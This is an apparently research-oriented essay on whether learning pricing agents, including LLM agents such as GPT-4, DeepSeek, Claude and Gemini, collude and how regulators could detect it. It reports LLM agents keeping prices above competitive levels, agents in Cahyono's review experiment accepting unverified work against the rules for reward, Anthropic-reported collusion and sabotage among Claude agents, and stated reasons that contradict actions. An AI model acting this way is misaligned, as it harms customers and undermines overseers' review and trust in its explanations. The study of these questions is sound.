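Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the 2020 market for runs of 300 rounds. Each agent received the prices of the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a computer program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

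Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both asked for the highest possible long-run profit and told the agent to explore different strategies. The first, here called the profit prompt, also told it not to do anything that undermines profitability. The second, the undercutting prompt, instead encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

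Over the last 50 rounds, prices under the undercutting prompt averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. The profit prompt produced substantially higher prices, some above the monopoly price, and combined profits close to the monopoly level. When the team repeated the profit-prompt runs with the newer GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79.

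The two prompts describe the same market and the same goal, so the difference in prices is hard to explain if the agents simply calculated their best strategy. The agents also did not differ in what they knew. When asked whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, agents with the profit prompt answered yes all 20 times. The wording may still have influenced which strategy an agent pursued, so this result does not rule out strategic behavior.

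Fish and colleagues also told the agents that profit is always better sooner than later. Prices averaged 1.685, almost the same as under the undercutting prompt that this one was based on. This is weak evidence against a threat, because even a very patient seller prefers to be paid sooner. An explicit discount factor of 0 is a stronger test, and it did bring language models down to the competitive price.

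### Does fear of a price war keep prices high?

Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues classified 221 of these as attempts to avoid one, and about 60 percent of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

To test whether such thoughts affect prices, the team used a method they call implantation. They reset a finished run to an earlier round, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted its insights, and let it set that round's price again. They repeated this with three sentences, for both agents in all 42 runs, in each of rounds 2 to 13. The resulting 3,024 prices averaged 0.039 higher than the originals, a difference of about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038.

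The two kinds of implanted sentence moved prices in opposite directions. Deleting the insights cannot explain that difference, so the agents do act on the content of their notes. It is less clear that fear of a price war caused the difference. One implanted sentence is an instruction to avoid drastic drops in the agent's price in order to prevent a price war, and an agent could follow that instruction while ignoring the reason. Implanting the same instruction with another reason, such as customers' dislike of changing prices, would help to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the reason.

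The price-war sentences raised prices by 0.058 under the undercutting prompt but only 0.020 under the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when they did not write about them. But if those agents were already charging more, they also had less room to raise their prices.

### How strongly do the agents respond to each other?

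Fish and colleagues next estimated how an agent's price depends on both sellers' prices in the previous round, using rounds 101 to 300. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The estimates show how much an agent's price changes for each 1.00 change in last round's prices:

| Model and prompt | Per 1.00 change in its own last price | Per 1.00 change in the rival's last price |
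|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit prompt | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 0.280 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit prompt | 0.919 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting prompt | 0.829 | 0.165 |

With GPT-4, the profit prompt led to higher prices and a stronger response to the rival, which Fish and colleagues consider consistent with a steeper reward-punishment scheme. Garra also found higher prices under the profit prompt, but a weaker response. In runs with the standard price scale, DeepSeek's prices averaged 1.73 under the profit prompt and 1.40, below the competitive price, under the undercutting prompt. Sellers can follow each other's prices down as well as up, so a positive response is not by itself a sign of collusion. Garra cautions that many prices may have settled before round 101, in which case the estimates mostly describe agents that were no longer changing much.

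The GPT-4 response also looks too weak to deter a price cut. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and one cuts its price to 1.58 for a single round, earning an extra 0.031. Under the profit-prompt estimates, the rival lowers its price by about 0.02 in the next round, and the reduction then roughly halves each round. The rival's lower prices cost the seller that made the cut about 0.021 in total, so the cut is still profitable. If that seller stayed at 1.58, the rival's price would settle near 1.74 and the seller would earn almost 5 percent more in every round. The Q-learning agents in the 2020 experiment lowered their own price by about 0.24 in response to a cut of this size.

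But these estimates come from ordinary play, and an agent might respond more strongly to a sudden, large price cut. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes a forced-deviation test suited to language models. The researchers copy the market and both agents mid-session. In one copy, they make a seller charge either the price that would earn it the most in a single round or 10 percent less than its current price. They then run both copies for six rounds with the same random seeds and compare them to see what the cut changed.

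They also calculate how far a rival that cared only about the current round would lower its price, since one seller's cut lowers the other's best price too. In their two-seller markets, this is between 0.29 and 0.43 for each 1.00 of the cut, and they call a response punishment only if it is larger. The GPT-4 agents' average response in the next round was 0.103, well below that range.

### Markets with different models

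Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied four sellers in a version of the same market, using a cheap model from each of four companies with its reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 rounds and recorded how often a firm lowered its price in the round after a rival newly undercut it. The price and profit figures below come from markets where all four sellers used the same model, while the response rates cover every market in which the model took part:

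| Model | Average final price | Profit gain | Cut its price after an undercut, rounds 2–30 | Cut its price after an undercut, rounds 31–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 54% | 18% |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 51% | 22% |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 63% | 31% |
| GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 23% | 30% |

The GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition because they charged so much that buyers left the market. Among the other three models, DeepSeek responded to undercutting most often and ended with the lowest prices. If retaliation were holding prices up, we would expect the opposite, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

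The early price cuts may not have been retaliation. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price, so lowering prices was in each firm's interest anyway. Once prices had settled, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to only about one undercut in five.

Even a rare response can deter undercutting if it is severe enough. By Lee's figures, a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while its three rivals charge the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for that round. In a price war at the competitive level, it would earn 0.08 per round. If the cut started such a war one time in five, the war would have to last about six rounds to cancel the gain. The response rates alone therefore don't establish whether undercutting was profitable. Many of the undercuts may also have been only a cent or two.

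In some Gemini markets, the threat of a price war cannot explain why prices stayed high. In 4 of the 20 runs, all four sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned about 0.034 each per round. Even a permanent price war at the competitive level would have more than doubled their profits. A single firm that cut its price to 1.79 would have earned about 0.54 in that round, 16 times as much. The sellers overlooked this cut despite their general knowledge of markets. An agent can know that lower prices attract buyers and still miss a profitable price cut if it stops experimenting after the first few rounds.

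High prices often persisted when the sellers used different models. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers reached an average profit gain of 73 percent, far above DeepSeek's 24 percent on its own. The Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79, so the DeepSeek sellers earned more. Lee attributes the lasting difference to the Gemini sellers' failure to retaliate. With one seller of each model, the profit gain was only 2 percent, and half the runs ended near the competitive level.

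AI companies have also found collusion in their own tests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents. A Chinese summary of that research, 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), says agents can come to collude on prices through public signals without communicating directly. Anthropic's researchers warn that individually harmless habits can add up to unwanted outcomes for a group, an explanation that does not require any agent to threaten another. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

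### Taking away the reward, the partner or the memory

Lee's sellers had no shared history at the start, so the mixed markets do not show what happens when an established partner leaves. Cahyono (2026) tested this in *Sticky Collusion*, using a setting without prices. Two agents repeatedly check computer code and then judge each other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log of how it was done. The logs never fit in the 200-character message channel, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. But the reward depends on whether the partner's work was correct, so accepting usually earns more.

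Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted. Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and restarted it under different conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models. Both agents accepted in the following shares of later episodes:

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
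| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with a penalty and an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are blank | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one agent with a new copy, the new agent never accepted. The experienced agent still accepted in 73 percent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent with DeepSeek and 56 percent with Gemini. When the reward continued, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini pairs with one experienced agent returned to joint acceptance faster than entirely new pairs reached it. Entirely new DeepSeek pairs started accepting so quickly that including an experienced agent could not make a pair noticeably faster.

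Cahyono's agents had learned that a summary was good enough evidence, whoever sent it, whereas the rematched Q-learning agents had learned responses that fitted only their original partners. What Cahyono's agents had learned also did not depend on a threat, since an agent following a reward-punishment scheme would have little reason to keep accepting the work of a partner that always rejected its own. Gemini and GPT-6-Luna agents did accept less often with the newcomer than with their old partner, so they were at least somewhat sensitive to its behavior.

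The habit depended on the agents' text memory. In a small trial, GPT-6-Luna agents that remembered only their last five episodes gradually stopped accepting as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. The agents also did little to protect each other. In another trial, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the full log had arrived. The partner lost 10 points if an agent answered honestly, but none of the 60 answers was a lie.

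Applying these results directly to pricing would be risky. In Cahyono's own pricing trial, only three of five markets met the definition of collusion, and fresh agents opened well above the monopoly price. Replacing one seller usually ended the collusion, but by raising prices, so the trial could not show whether a collusive habit survives a change of partner.

### What do stated reasons add?

A language model can write that it is keeping its price high to avoid a price war, which gives researchers a specific hypothesis to test. But Fish et al. and Lee both warn, citing earlier research, that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its action.

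Lee's results include clear mismatches between what sellers wrote and how they priced. The Gemini sellers that were stuck at 3.00 described their situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave, although undercutting would have multiplied their profit. DeepSeek sellers wrote about collusion in 34 percent of their notes, more than any other model, yet their markets were much more competitive than Claude's or Gemini's. Some called their prices tacit collusion even when those prices had settled near the competitive level. Counting such words would be a poor way to rank models by how high they keep prices.

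An agent's stated reasons can also contradict its actions. After learning that the reward had stopped, one of Cahyono's DeepSeek agents wrote that it should still follow protocol, then accepted work that the protocol required it to reject. When Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna agents that a new agent had replaced their partner, none of their 146 explanations mentioned the change. Their acceptance rate did not change either, so these explanations seem to have been accurate in leaving out the new partner.

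An agent's promises are no better as evidence. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no. That answer could be sincere if collusion means forming a cartel in the usual sense, and the model could still set high prices in a market where nobody has made an agreement.

Implantation is more informative than reading the notes because it measures how changing the text affects the price. Researchers could also change the facts behind a stated reason. If an agent gives the risk of a price war as its reason for keeping its price high, they could tell it that its rival's price will stay fixed for the rest of the game. If that was the real reason, the agent should then undercut its rival. If it keeps its price high, either it has not understood the new information or something else was keeping the price up.

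## Can an outside observer tell strategy from artifact?

In experiments, researchers can freeze an agent's policy, rewrite its notes, or force it to cut its price. A competition authority investigating a real market usually sees only past prices, and sales if the firms hand over the data. To learn how sellers respond to undercutting, it has to wait for a price cut, and trained agents rarely make one. Under the exploration schedule of the 2020 experiment, two agents that have trained for 2 million rounds together make less than one random price change on average in the next 1,000 rounds.

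Even a record that contains a price cut can fit both explanations. Suppose an authority observes this in the two-price market:

| Round | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–400 | high | high |
| 401 | low | high |
| 402 | low | low |
| 403–1,000 | high | high |

Two win-stay lose-shift sellers, each of which has a real threat against undercutting, would produce this record after a single random cut by seller 1. The mismatched pair that den Boer and colleagues constructed would produce the same record, although seller 2 in that pair could undercut forever without a response. The authority could tell the pairs apart only if seller 2 also happened to make a cut of its own. In a real market, it would also have to rule out a fall in costs or demand as the reason both prices dropped.

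### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database since 2013. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these data to study margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, after pricing software that learns from data became widely available in 2017.

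The team could not see which stations used the software, so it looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary of the study by team members Clark and Ershov (2023), lists four signs: how often a station changes its price, how quickly it responds to rivals, and how strongly it reacts to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each sign, the team found the week with the sharpest change. It counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

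Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in other ways, such as having better managers. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters can subsidize the software for reasons unrelated to any one station. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent if all of them adopted and did not rise otherwise.

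An earlier version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), gives more detail on areas with two stations. Margins did not change if only one station adopted the pricing software, but rose by 3.2 cents per liter if both did. The rise began only about a year after both had adopted it. Stations in these areas also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with a cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The team concluded that the software had learned that undercutting would not be profitable.

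This is good evidence that the software weakened competition. If it had only improved the stations' forecasts of demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. The same result is much weaker evidence of how the software weakened competition. A threat could explain why both stations had to adopt the software, but so could correlated experiments, which also need two learning agents.

The year's delay is also ambiguous, because it fits both agents that slowly learn to retaliate and agents that slowly stop testing lower prices. Neither could have happened within a year if the agents learned as slowly as those in the simulations. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that German stations were changing prices more than 20 times a day by early 2026. Twenty changes a day add up to only 7,300 a year, while the simulated agents in the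 2020 market needed at least 400,000 rounds. Commercial software trains on historical data first, but Clark and Ershov say its developers reveal little about how it works.

The quick response to price cuts is the most direct evidence of a deterrent. However, the team used response speed as one of the signs to identify adopters, so this selection may account for part of the change. Selection would not easily explain why the stations responded faster to cuts but not to rises. Still, competitive sellers also lower their prices when a rival does, and the study does not calculate whether the stations lost money by cutting prices.

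The stations may also have shared a software supplier. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If neighboring stations used the same program, it could have coordinated their prices without any agent learning to threaten another. Clark and Ershov did not observe which software competing stations used, and they recommend that authorities take a census.

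### Checking what an agent can see

An authority could inspect the software's inputs instead of its prices. Harrington suggested in the article that defined collusion that the law could prohibit pricing rules that depend on a rival's past prices, at least in a market as simple as the standard one. Courthoud tested whether such a ban would be enough, using agents that saw only their own last price. The market had five possible prices, and its products were closer substitutes than in the 2020 version.

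Across 100 runs, prices ended closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. When Courthoud forced one agent to cut its price, the rival could not see the cut and kept its price high. The first agent then lowered its price further, lost profit for a few rounds and returned to the high price. Courthoud calls this self-punishment and argues that it meets Harrington's definition of collusion.

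A made-up example shows why the agent doesn't learn to undercut. Suppose the product-differentiation parameter in the demand formula is 0.05 instead of 0.25, and both sellers charge 1.80 and earn 0.396 each. One seller cuts its price to 1.60 and earns 0.589. Its own policy then sets 1.10, which earns only 0.100, before returning to 1.80. After discounting, the seller has gained 0.193 and lost 0.282, so the cut looks like a mistake. If it had stayed at 1.60, it would have earned 49 percent more in every round. To discover this, it must pick 1.60 at random twice in a row, which almost never happens once exploration has faded.

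The high price in this example depends on the seller's own error, so the collusion is spurious, even though a forced price cut loses money. Courthoud's experiment shows that hiding rivals' prices does not guarantee competition, but not that agents can threaten each other without seeing those prices.

Courthoud also proposed using retraining to detect collusion. In both the market with hidden prices and the 2020 version, an agent retrained against a frozen rival learned to exploit it. When the rival always charged the competitive price, retraining changed nothing.

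Retraining in a live market would be expensive, and every rival would have to stop learning in the meantime. Courthoud therefore tried a version that uses only one firm's records. For each state and price, it calculates the best policy from the most recent profit and the state that followed. The resulting policies charged more competitive prices, except when the rival was already competitive. But a single past observation for each price is a poor guide to how the rival behaves now, and in the 2020 market the policies did not earn significantly more.

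### Auditing regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit based on regret, which is the extra profit a seller could have earned by charging different prices if everyone else's prices had stayed the same. External regret compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Calibrated regret compares it with what the seller could have earned by replacing each price it used with another, for example every 1.78 with 1.66 and every 1.70 with 1.62. A seller passes if its calibrated regret is close to zero.

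One of their examples shows why the choice matters. Seller 1 has a unit cost of 0.1, and each buyer's values for the two products are drawn at random between 0 and 1. Seller 1 can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while seller 2 always charges 0.66. If seller 1 couldn't recognize those buyers, the competitive prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55.

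Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer. Always charging the best single price, about 0.52, would earn it 0.177, so external regret does not reveal a problem. But if seller 1 charged 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, it would earn 0.191, so its calibrated regret is at least 0.013.

Because regret holds the rival's prices fixed, it ignores retaliation. Retraining against a frozen rival takes retaliation into account. In the two-price market, the two tests give these results:

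| Pair of sellers | Gain per round from retraining one seller | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both always price high | 0.0304 | 0.0304 |
| Both play win-stay lose-shift | 0 | 0.0304 |
| Both always price low | 0 | 0 |

The audit identifies high prices but doesn't show whether a threat supports them. To separate these three pairs, an authority would also need retraining, which identifies the missed opportunity. Retraining alone would not be enough because it cannot distinguish a perfect threat from competition.

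Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller may fail the audit without colluding. A later article, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), argues that this does little harm because firms can easily find algorithms that optimize well enough to pass.

To calculate regret, the auditor has to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. The original audit requires the seller to give every price some chance of being chosen in every round. If a price has a 5 percent chance, the auditor multiplies the sales from rounds with that price by 20 to make up for the rounds without it. The 2025 version lets sellers avoid some prices. For an untested price, the auditor assumes that the seller would have sold as much as at the next lower price it did use, or would have served the whole market if it used no lower price. This is the assumption least favorable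 to the seller, so a seller that never varies its price will usually fail.

Passing shows that, during the audited period, the seller's prices were close to the best available given some cost the auditor considers plausible. If every seller passes at its true cost, prices should be competitive. But passing doesn't certify the software, because a seller could toss a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm and pass whenever the competitive one ran.

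Whether a seller passes an audit can also depend on what the auditor knows about its costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated Q-learning sellers without memory, which usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 if the auditor assumed a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible.

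The audit may also need a lot of data. The 2025 formula guarantees 95 percent reliability only after about 7 billion rounds if there are ten prices up to 1, the regret threshold is 0.01, and each price in use has at least a 5 percent chance of being chosen. The simulations ran for a million rounds, so less data may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues consider the method better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

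### High prices without a threat or a mistake

Prices can still be high if only one seller would pass the audit. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) studied two sellers that deploy their software one after the other. The first uses a no-regret algorithm, whose external regret shrinks toward zero whatever its rival does. The second chooses its prices to earn as much as it can against that algorithm. They proved that if the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn a substantial part of what a monopolist would.

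Suppose, for example, that production costs nothing and one buyer per round buys from the cheaper seller, at any price up to 1. Ordinary competition would push the price almost to zero. The optimizer instead draws a random price each round. For any p from 0.37 up to but not including 1, the price exceeds p with probability 0.37/p, so the optimizer charges the maximum price of 1 in 37 percent of rounds.

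If the learner charges p, it sells only when the optimizer charges more, which happens with probability 0.37/p, so it earns p × 0.37/p = 0.37 per round on average. Every price in the range is equally good for the learner, but the optimizer can make a price just below 1 the best with a tiny adjustment. Once the learner settles there, it sells in 37 percent of rounds. The optimizer sells in the other 63 percent at an average price of 0.58, so it earns about 0.37 per round too. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, which matches the minimum that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed numerically.

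Neither seller has overlooked a profitable price cut. The learner cannot do better against these random prices. The optimizer could earn nearly 1 for a while by always charging slightly less than the learner, but the learner would then start undercutting it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also proved that, if the learner's algorithm eliminates calibrated regret, the optimizer can draw its prices from a fixed distribution that leaves neither seller able to gain by switching algorithms.

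The optimizer does not threaten the learner either, because its random prices do not depend on what the learner does. The learner's reactions do discourage constant undercutting, but it reacts only to raise its own profit, as any competitive seller would, and gives up no profit to punish its rival. The outcome is therefore neither genuine nor spurious collusion in the usual sense. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues attribute it to commitment, meaning that a seller who deploys an algorithm fixes in advance how it will respond to its rival.

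Retraining would give the wrong diagnosis here because the frozen learner could not adapt. A retrained optimizer could undercut it indefinitely, so the original optimizer would appear to have missed an opportunity. Hartline and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the regret audit would correctly flag the optimizer's prices. With the learner's price fixed near 1, the optimizer could have earned nearly 1 per round instead of 0.37. An audit of external regret alone is less reliable, because Hartline and colleagues also constructed a market in which both sellers' external regret vanishes even though prices are above the competitive level in a constant share of rounds.

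The result depends on how the second seller behaves. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices in the simple market become competitive if both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms, which rarely choose a price that has clearly earned less than another on average.

### Which remedies fit which diagnosis?

If retaliation keeps prices high, a regulator could try to hide rivals' prices from the software, but that can backfire. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) studies a retail petrol market in which one firm lost access to detailed, frequent data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement. Competition then weakened. Byrne and colleagues explain that not knowing rivals' prices can commit a firm to its own price, which leads to higher margins. A rule that applied to every firm, rather than just one, might work differently.

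If high prices come from a failure to learn, changing the learning rule is more promising. Bichler and colleagues proved that mean-based algorithms reach the competitive price, or one close to it, in several standard markets. But better learning can also help agents with memory discover threats that keep prices high. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring every seller to pass a regret audit, because sellers with high prices would fail it whether those prices came from threats or mistakes. The regulator would still need good information about costs.

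Breaking up established pairs lowers prices only until the rematched agents have adapted to each other. A regulator also cannot re-pair petrol stations, but it could require neighboring stations to use different software. That would help if the cause is correlated learning or a shared supplier. It would help less if the software uses a threat that carries over to new rivals, such as the rule Werner tested on human sellers.

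Direct limits on prices do not require a diagnosis, but they have to limit the right thing. Since April 1, 2026, German petrol stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, and may lower them at any time. The rule does not cap how high prices go, and a station can still respond to a rival's cut immediately. Jung and colleagues estimate that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents per liter in the first two weeks, with no significant change for diesel.

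This estimate is uncertain because the rule applied to every station at once, during an energy crisis, and left no comparison group. The effect also weakened over time. But ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reports that the lower prices supporters had hoped for had still not arrived by September, when the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, discussed abolishing the rule. A cap on the price itself would limit overcharging whatever its cause, but the regulator would need to know the sellers' costs to set one.

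## What can these tests establish about intent?

A regulator can choose a remedy without knowing whether anyone meant to keep prices high, but blame often depends on intent. The experiments bear on several claims about a pair of sellers, and evidence for a modest claim can easily pass for evidence of a stronger one. The table lists five, starting with the weakest:

| Claim | Test that bears on it | What the test leaves open |
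|---|---|---|
| The outcome harms customers | Compare prices with those of one-round competition | Why prices are high |
| The policy responds to deviations | Force a deviation and record the prices | Whether deviating loses money overall |
| The response makes deviating unprofitable | Calculate the best plan against the frozen policy | How the response came to be in the policy |
| Training kept the response because it deters the rival | Repeat the training with a rival that the response cannot influence | Whether the agent represents that effect |
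| The agent represents the effect and acts for its sake | Guarantee the effect and see whether the agent's policy changes | Whether the guarantee changed anything else |

The evidence for harm is strong. In the 15-price market, nearly all trained pairs also respond to a forced price cut. Their response usually makes a single cut unprofitable, but it rarely deters the best-planned deviation.

There is much less evidence about why training kept the response, and the Q-learning formula gives some reason to doubt that deterrence was the cause. Suppose seller 2 undercuts seller 1, and seller 1 responds with a low price. The formula credits the response with that round's profit and the value of the state that follows. Deterrence raises seller 1's profit only later, if seller 2 learns over several such episodes to stop undercutting. The extra profit then raises the value of every choice that eventually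 leads back to high prices, including not responding. Seller 2's restraint is easier to explain, because seller 1's response directly lowers seller 2's estimate of the value of undercutting.

Researchers could test this by training an agent against a recording of another agent's prices, which cannot react. If the agent still learned to drop its price after a cut, deterrence would not be needed to explain the response. If the agent did not learn this, the result would be harder to interpret, because a recorded rival also cannot reward the agent by returning to a high price.

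### Two definitions of intention

To test the strongest claim, researchers need a definition of acting for the sake of an effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe an agent by its beliefs about causes and effects, with probabilities attached, and by a utility function that scores outcomes. They define three kinds of intention:

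- An agent intended an action if it had an alternative and expected no alternative to be better.
- An agent intends to affect certain variables by an action if some alternative would be at least as good once those variables were fixed at the values the action gives them. The set of fixed variables must contain nothing unnecessary.
- An agent intends to bring about a particular outcome if it intends to affect that variable, considers the outcome possible, and expects no other possible outcome to be better.

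For example, a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the death if the patient dies.

Whether an effect counts as intended under the definition depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both effects if the alternative is having no job, but only intends to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay.

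*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar idea. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good, provided that action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

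Their formal definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π′:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′, with the chosen outcomes fixed at their values under π

As in the earlier definition, the fixed set must include only necessary outcomes. Several outcomes can count as intended together if none of them alone would make the alternative good enough.

Ward and colleagues also give a version that doesn't require knowing an agent's beliefs. It uses a policy oracle, a rule that gives the policy the agent would adopt after each possible change to its environment. The agent behaviorally intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes its policy. They prove that this version agrees with the belief-based one for an agent that adopts the best policy after every change and switches only when it gains from switching.

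Ward and colleagues applied the behavioral version of their test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running to the right, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behavior. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change its behavior, which Ward and colleagues count as evidence that it intended to get the coin.

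### Would a Q-learner still answer an undercut?

Suppose both sellers in the two-price market play win-stay lose-shift and have been pricing high. Seller 1 could gain 0.0304 by undercutting once, but would lose 0.1089 in the next round after discounting. Now suppose an experimenter guarantees that seller 2 will price high in the next round whatever seller 1 does. Seller 1 could then gain the 0.0304 without the later loss, so an optimizing seller would undercut. By Ward and colleagues' definition, an optimizing seller that prices high without the guarantee therefore does so in order to keep its rival's price high.

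Suppose instead that seller 2 has just undercut seller 1 and is about to price low again. Seller 1 earns 0.2229 this round if it prices low and 0.1180 if it prices high. This difference remains even if seller 2 is guaranteed to return to the high price next round. If seller 2 is guaranteed to price high this round as well, pricing low still earns seller 1 more, 0.3679 against 0.3375. An optimizing seller would therefore still answer the undercut with a low price.

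Restoring seller 2's high price can still be one of seller 1's reasons for pricing low. Suppose the experimenter guarantees seller 1 a profit of 0.2229 this round even if it prices high. Pricing low would still be better for seller 1, because seller 2 returns to the high price only after a round in which both price low. If the experimenter also guarantees seller 2's return, seller 1 no longer has a reason to prefer the low price. Seller 1's current profit and seller 2's return therefore count as intended together.

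Seller 2's loss makes undercutting unprofitable, but it does not count as intended. When seller 2 is frozen, it reacts to prices and not to its own profit, so its loss does not help seller 1. An apparent punishment can deter a rival without being intended to hurt it.

The average response in the 2020 market is similarly ambiguous. After a forced cut, the deviating seller charged about 1.55 in the next round and its rival about 1.54. The rival had an immediate reason to lower its price, since it earned roughly 0.255 at that price and would have earned 0.199 by staying at 1.78. A response that reduced the rival's profit in the same round would be better evidence that it was acting to produce a later effect.

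### Why a frozen table cannot answer the question

The comparison above assumes a seller that optimizes. A frozen Q-learner observes only the last two prices, so it cannot take account of a guarantee about its rival's next move. After an undercut, it looks up the same row and charges the same price whether or not the experimenter has fixed that move. Its policy oracle returns the same policy after every change, so by the behavioral definition it intends nothing. The CoinRun agents could react because they could see where the coin was.

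Retraining allows the guarantee to affect the agent's estimates. The experimenter freezes the rival's policy, overrides its next price and switches the agent's exploration and learning back on. This needs a control in which the agent retrains against the same rival without the guarantee, since it may abandon the high price anyway. With enough exploration, the agent should learn these prices for the state in which both sellers priced high:

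| Agent that retrains | Without the guarantee | With the rival's high price guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Either seller in a win-stay lose-shift pair | high | low |
| Seller 1 in den Boer and colleagues' mismatched pair | high | low |
| Seller 2 in the mismatched pair | low | low |
| Either seller in a pair that always prices high | low | low |

The guarantee changes the result only for the win-stay lose-shift sellers and for seller 1 in the mismatched pair. The other sellers give up the high price with or without the guarantee.

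This test still does not show that an agent represents its rival's reaction. Any intention the test reveals belongs to the learning program, which can adapt, not to the frozen table that a firm might deploy. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that any system that adapts may count as having intent under the behavioral definition. They consider the definition more appropriate the closer a system comes to a rational agent.

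Inspecting the table does not help much either. It has no separate entry for the rival's next price, so researchers cannot change only the expected retaliation. An agent that explicitly forecast its rival's price would be easier to test, because researchers could change the forecast and see whether the agent still priced high.

Researchers can tell a language model that an outcome is guaranteed, but the statement may also affect the model's behavior in other ways. In one of Ward and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. This doesn't establish that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues point out that the added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm.

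### Beliefs that the agents never test

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest, as an interpretation rather than a proven result, that their trained pairs are in a self-confirming equilibrium. In game theory, this means that each player does the best it can given its beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise.

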